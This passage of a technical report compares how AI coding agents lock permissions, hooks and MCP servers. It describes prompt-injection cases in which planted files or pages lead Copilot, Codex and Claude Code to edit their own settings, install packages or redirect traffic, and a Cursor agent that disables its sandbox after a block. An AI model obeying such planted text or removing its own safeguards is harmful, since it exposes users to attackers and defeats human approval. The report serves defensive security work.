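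In VS Code's rules for terminal commands, setting a command to `false` makes it require approval but doesn't block it. In Copilot sessions, the host program may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks these rules, so a command set to `false` can still run without a prompt. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes automatic approval in the terminal as a convenience, "not a security boundary", and recommends a sandbox or container for risky work.

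### Administrator-controlled settings in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex let an organisation set limits that projects and users can't loosen. An administrator can deliver these limits through a cloud console, device-management software or a system file.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| If a lower setting conflicts | The organisation's value wins, though for some settings a stricter lower value still counts | Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user |
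| Limiting hooks | `allowManagedHooksOnly` | `allow_managed_hooks_only` |
| Limiting MCP servers | `allowedMcpServers`, with a lock that ignores other levels' lists | An `mcp_servers` list; an empty list disables all servers |
| If the cloud policy can't be fetched | An administrator can make the command-line program refuse to start | Codex continues without it, unless it has a valid saved copy |

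The last row shows the most important difference. Codex lets people keep working during an outage, but its restriction disappears when the network fails, so it is a poor defence against someone who can interfere with the network. An organisation can avoid this by also putting the policy in a file on each machine.

Codex administrators also need to put restrictions, such as sandbox settings, in the right file. OpenAI distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Even a requirement may not block every way of reading the same data. On Windows, a rule against reading certain files applies to Codex's file tools but not to shell commands.

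According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code assumes a strict value if an important lock's value is invalid. For example, it treats an unreadable value for `allowManagedHooksOnly` as `true`. But if a policy file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code reports the error and applies nothing from the file, so one missing comma could remove every restriction in it.

A loose cloud policy can also displace a strict one on the device, because Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked policy source and ignores most of the others. Administrators can merge the sources instead, but this combines their lists of permissions and hooks. Anthropic advises merging only if an administrator controls every source, the same precaution the set rule requires.

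Claude Code doesn't fetch the cloud policy when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points somewhere other than Anthropic's service. A trusted project can probably still set that variable. If setting it there also stops the fetch, one line in a repository could both redirect the user's traffic and drop the company's cloud policy. This is another reason to keep a copy of the policy on the machine.

Anthropic also acknowledges that someone with administrator rights on their own computer can edit the policy there, and that the policy doesn't apply to other programs. A developer who also uses Codex needs a separate policy for it.

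### Three kinds of lock

People use the word "lock" for mechanisms that work quite differently.

| Kind of lock | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A read-only value | In Pimcore, only administrators can change which account an agent runs as | The administrator may have chosen a bad value |
| A setting that a lower level can't override | Claude Code's managed settings | Someone may change the higher level or use another program |
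| Content fixed by a hash or signature | A signed hook in JACS | Someone may have approved or signed harmful content |

Pimcore enforces its read-only `executionUser` field well. The server rejects changes from anyone who isn't an administrator, and if the account it names doesn't exist, the session fails instead of running as another user. But the lock doesn't ensure that the account is a good choice. Pimcore warns that it may have more access than the people chatting with the agent, who could then learn things they aren't allowed to see.

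If a hash is stored in the file it protects, as in `garden-diary`, someone who edits the instructions can also replace the hash. Codex avoids this by keeping its hook hashes elsewhere. Alternatively, the author can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid one for the changed text.

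In both cases, the host program has to make the comparison, which four coding agents failed to do for pinned plugins.

#### JACS

JACS wraps an agent's files in signed documents. Most types of document can include a file's content or refer to the file by path and hash, but hooks must include the content. This closes the gap in Codex's hook approvals, except for anything the hook downloads when it runs.

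A JACS signature also doesn't necessarily come from the author. A document can record its origin as `adopted`, which JACS defines as content that an agent found unsigned and then signed itself. A valid signature on an adopted skill shows that nobody has changed it since it was adopted, but not that it was safe before then.

JACS signs documents with the agent's private key and gives the agent tools for signing, updating and adopting them. If a prompt injection gets the agent to sign a malicious hook, the hook will pass every check. The lock protects against outsiders who edit files without going through the agent, but an organisation that also wants protection from the agent's mistakes should have a person hold the key that signs hooks.

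#### Portable Agent Memory

Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, proposes a way to move memory between agents that use different models. Verification has three steps:

1. The program recomputes the hash of each memory entry and compares it with the entry's ID, which is supposed to be that hash.
2. It checks the links between entries. An entry derived from an earlier one contains the earlier one's ID, so a change to the original breaks the link.
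3. It computes a hash of the whole collection and checks the operator's signature on it.

The signature is essential because an attacker who changed one entry could recompute every hash that depends on it. In tests, the software detected all 1,000 changes to individual fields and all 500 changes to links. These results suggest that the code works as intended, but hashes are expected to catch such changes.

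The protocol also has signed access tokens, which are closer to restricted-tool flags. Each token specifies which agent may use it, which parts of the memory it covers, which actions it permits and when it expires. For example, a token might let an agent read facts and infer new ones from them, but not export them.

None of this helps if the memory was already malicious when the operator signed it, which Ravindran calls poisoning the source agent's memory. The malicious TanStack packages showed the same limit of signing, since their provenance signatures were genuine. To counter poisoned memory, the protocol marks recalled text as data and disables phrases that look like instructions. None of 200 attack patterns got through, but the patterns were already known and the software contains rules written for several of them, so an attacker who studied those rules might do better.

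Portable Agent Memory covers an agent's knowledge but doesn't lock the hooks, tool code or server entries that might arrive in the same export.

### Agents that can edit their own permissions

A flag offers little protection if the agent it restricts can change it. GitHub Copilot had this flaw in 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by the researcher who reported the flaw, Copilot could write to project files without asking and saved the changes to disk immediately. One of those files was the project's VS Code settings file, which could contain a setting that approved all of Copilot's actions.

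An attacker could plant a prompt injection in source code, a web page or a GitHub issue. If Copilot's model followed the injected instructions, it added the setting to the file. This immediately turned off the confirmation prompts, so the model could then run a terminal command of the attacker's choice without the user's approval.

Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, said it already knew of the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. The flaw, CVE-2025-53773, has a score of 7.8 (high) in Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) shows that CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 13 August, the day after the flaw became public. Embrace The Red pointed to other files that an agent might edit to the same effect, including VS Code tasks, MCP server lists and the settings of another agent in the same folder.

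#### Forever Security's tests

The general problem remained. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), the security company Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 an attack it had found on a customer's computer. An `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder had led a coding agent to try to install a malicious npm package. A website can save a file to that folder without a click, and operating systems that warn people about downloaded programs don't warn them about plain text files.

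Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the researchers ran Codex in a folder with that file. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task they gave it. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The file was 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

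For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to save a settings change that redirected the agent's model requests to their server, which they presented as a company gateway. Claude Code saved the change about half the time, and the researchers used a captured login token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code during the same session.

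| Agent | What the file led it to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Add a server to its settings and install a package | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Redirect its model requests | About 50% |
| Claude Code | Run code in the same session | About 20% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products because the files and goals were different, although the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool. Forever Security sells software that monitors agents, and used data from it to estimate that half of its customers sometimes run an agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers may not be typical. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the customers had started Claude Code in that folder more than 1,300 times.

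In these attacks, as in the Copilot one, the model reads the hostile text and makes the edit, so a refusal at that point would stop the attack. But Codex changed the settings for the user's whole account, so every later session in any project started the attacker's server without the attacker having to persuade a model again.

The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is doing its job. That is fair as far as reading the file goes, but it is a weak defence of letting the agent edit its own server list, which it doesn't need to do to follow a project's guidelines. Microsoft treated much the same ability in Copilot as a vulnerability. Organisations can already block part of the attack. An administrator's list of approved MCP servers should keep Codex from starting the added server, and a managed value for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`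 should override the redirected address in Claude Code.

An agent may also remove a restriction without an attacker telling it to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which Forever Security used a web page to trick Cursor's agent into requesting a harmful command. The user approved the command with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. Restrictions are therefore safest in a file that the agent has no permission to write, which on a personal computer means a file that needs administrator rights to change.

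### Convenience and approval fatigue

People remove restrictions that slow them down. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that an untrusted project is unusable in an AI coding tool, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt provides no protection. His claim is too strong for people who only want to read the code, which Restricted Mode allows, but closer to the truth for those who want an agent's help, because Restricted Mode turns agents off.

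A strict lock can also cause failures that are hard to diagnose. Claude Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code and gets access to a user's folders through permission rules that the app supplies. If a company allows only its own rules, Claude Code drops the app's rules. In sessions that ask before edits, Cowork can't display the approval prompt, so it reports every file save as blocked. To fix this, an administrator has to add the folders to the company's policy. In Pimcore, removing the `skill` tool stops every skill from reaching the agent, without an error message.

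Approval flags can also cause fatigue, because users have to answer the same questions repeatedly. One remedy is to let each approval cover slightly more. In Copilot sessions, VS Code lets users approve a single web host, one folder or a command prefix such as `npm run build`, either for the session or permanently. This removes repeated questions without approving every use of a tool.

VS Code can also have a model judge each call and ask the user only about calls it doesn't approve. Microsoft warns that the judge makes mistakes. The AI Now researchers exploited similar modes in Claude Code and Codex by disguising a hostile program as part of a routine security check. The same files worked on four models without an approval prompt. A model that filters approvals is useful for everyday commands, but a few tools should have a fixed rule that a person must approve every call. In VS Code, the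 setting for this is `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`.

### Flags that a trigger can bypass

Most restricted-tool flags apply when a model requests a tool, but a trigger may start the same action without that request. For example, one Kiro agent file can contain a list of excluded tools, a command that starts an MCP server and, for the command-line program, hooks. In Kiro's example of the older format, a hook runs `git status` when the agent starts. Kiro describes the exclusion list as a limit on the agent's tools, so excluding the shell tool probably wouldn't stop that hook.

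Organisations therefore need separate restrictions for what starts without a model.

| Host program | Limits on the model's calls | Limits on startup commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules | Locks on hooks and MCP servers |
| Codex | Command rules and sandbox modes | Locks on hooks and MCP servers |
| VS Code | Tool and terminal approvals | Restricted Mode, until the user trusts the folder |
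| GitHub Copilot | Approval prompts | A list of allowed MCP servers, and a sandbox that can include them |

Copilot's sandbox option limits what a server can do after it starts. GitHub's sample policy prevents users from bypassing the sandbox and makes it mandatory, so the server won't silently run unsandboxed on a machine that can't provide a sandbox.

If a trigger calls a tool through the host program's tool list, the host program can apply the tool's flag to that call too. A flag that denies the tool is then safer than one that asks for approval, because there may be no one present to approve the call. Claude Code's mods, for example, can skip approval prompts but not rules that forbid a tool.

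These flags don't restrict code that never uses the tool list, such as the `greet` block in `garden-diary`. Only sandboxing the process or refusing to start it restricts such code.
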